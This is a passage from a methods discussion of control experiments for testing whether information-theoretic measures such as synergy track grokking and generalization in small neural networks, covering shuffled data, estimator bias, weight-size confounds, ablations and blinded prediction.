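Two kinds of shuffling are useful. The first replaces the answers in an addition table with random numbers before training. The network can still memorize the table, but there is no rule to discover. This would help settle whether regularization can produce the fall in complexity without generalization, a question DeMoss and colleagues left open. If a network trained on random answers with the same regularization showed a similar fall while still fitting its training set, the fall couldn't be a sign of generalization.

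The second kind of control shuffles the recorded activations, without changing training, to reveal errors in the estimate. Suppose two neurons and a target are unrelated, and a researcher rounds each to ten levels. With 10,000 samples, the simplest estimate gives about 0.065 bits of information in the two neurons together and 0.006 bits in each one alone. The minimum rule then gives about 0.06 bits of synergy, though the true value is zero. Shuffling the target among the samples and repeating the calculation shows how much of a result comes from this bias.

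For time series, Riedl and Rosas recommend shuffling whole blocks of the record to preserve short-range patterns in time. They also recommend a matched comparison for each condition, because a change in the entropy of the sources can look like a change in synergy. In a study of training, each checkpoint therefore needs its own shuffled version. They suggest testing the whole procedure on cases with known answers, such as a copied bit, XOR, AND and a target made up of two separate coin flips.

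#### Weight size alone

Weight decay shrinks the weights while many networks are generalizing. In most of Truong's runs, weight size peaked before grokking, so any measure that tracks weight size could seem to give an early warning.

In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying every weight by the same positive factor doesn't change which answer gets the highest score. A researcher can therefore shrink the weights of a memorizing checkpoint until they are as small as those of a later, generalizing one. The shrunken network still memorizes, so if the measure now gives the later checkpoint's value, it was tracking weight size. Shrinking the weights changes the loss, so for measures that use the loss, the researcher can instead enlarge the later checkpoint's weights by scaling each neuron's incoming weights up and its outgoing weights down by the same factor, which leaves the loss unchanged.

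### Controls that should give a signal

A measure that never responds would pass every test described so far, so researchers also need cases where they know what should happen. The strongest are those where they can control when the change occurs. For example, the percolation model of Lubana and colleagues predicts that the change comes twice as late when the language has four times as many properties. A measure that tracks the underlying change should shift by the same factor, while one that tracks general progress in training probably wouldn't.

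Researchers must decide beforehand which structure they expect the measure to detect. Lubana and colleagues allow for structures as fine as the attention heads behind in-context learning and as coarse as the rules of grammar. A measure might detect one but not the other.

Different bases and estimators should agree on when the change happens and in which direction, even if they give different numbers of bits. A Gaussian estimate and a binned one could still disagree, because the Gaussian estimate misses the synergy in modular addition. If they do, researchers should show that the binned estimate recovers the known answer for a, b and a + b before they rely on it.

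Interventions test whether the network's behaviour depends on the parts that a measure picks out. Researchers can remove those parts from the trained network and compare the damage with the damage from removing other parts of the same layer whose outputs are similarly large. Riedl and Rosas add that synergy in a system's behaviour doesn't prove that its mechanism involves interactions among many parts. For example, the parity of two coins left untouched has a positive Ψ, although the coins never interact. To support a claim about the mechanism, Riedl and Rosas recommend removing parts, or fitting models with increasingly complex interactions and comparing their fit.

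Researchers can also prevent the reorganization itself. For example, a one-layer transformer can't form induction heads, so a measure that tracks them should show their signature only in deeper models. Changing the measured quantity directly, for instance by penalizing O-information during training, gives results that are harder to interpret. If the penalty delays generalization, it may have done so by disrupting the gradients. The same doubt applies to the attempt to prevent the collapse in spectral entropy.

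Small arithmetic networks take so little compute to train that researchers could run most of these controls together. They could use one set of seeds to choose the parts, the estimator and the size of change that counts as a transition. They could then train a second set, including some networks on shuffled answers, and give the checkpoints to an analyst who doesn't know which networks those are. The analyst would predict which networks will generalize, and when, using only checkpoints from before test accuracy rises. The analyst should also make the same predictions from weight size and training loss alone, because a formal measure justifies its extra choices only if it predicts better than these simpler quantities.
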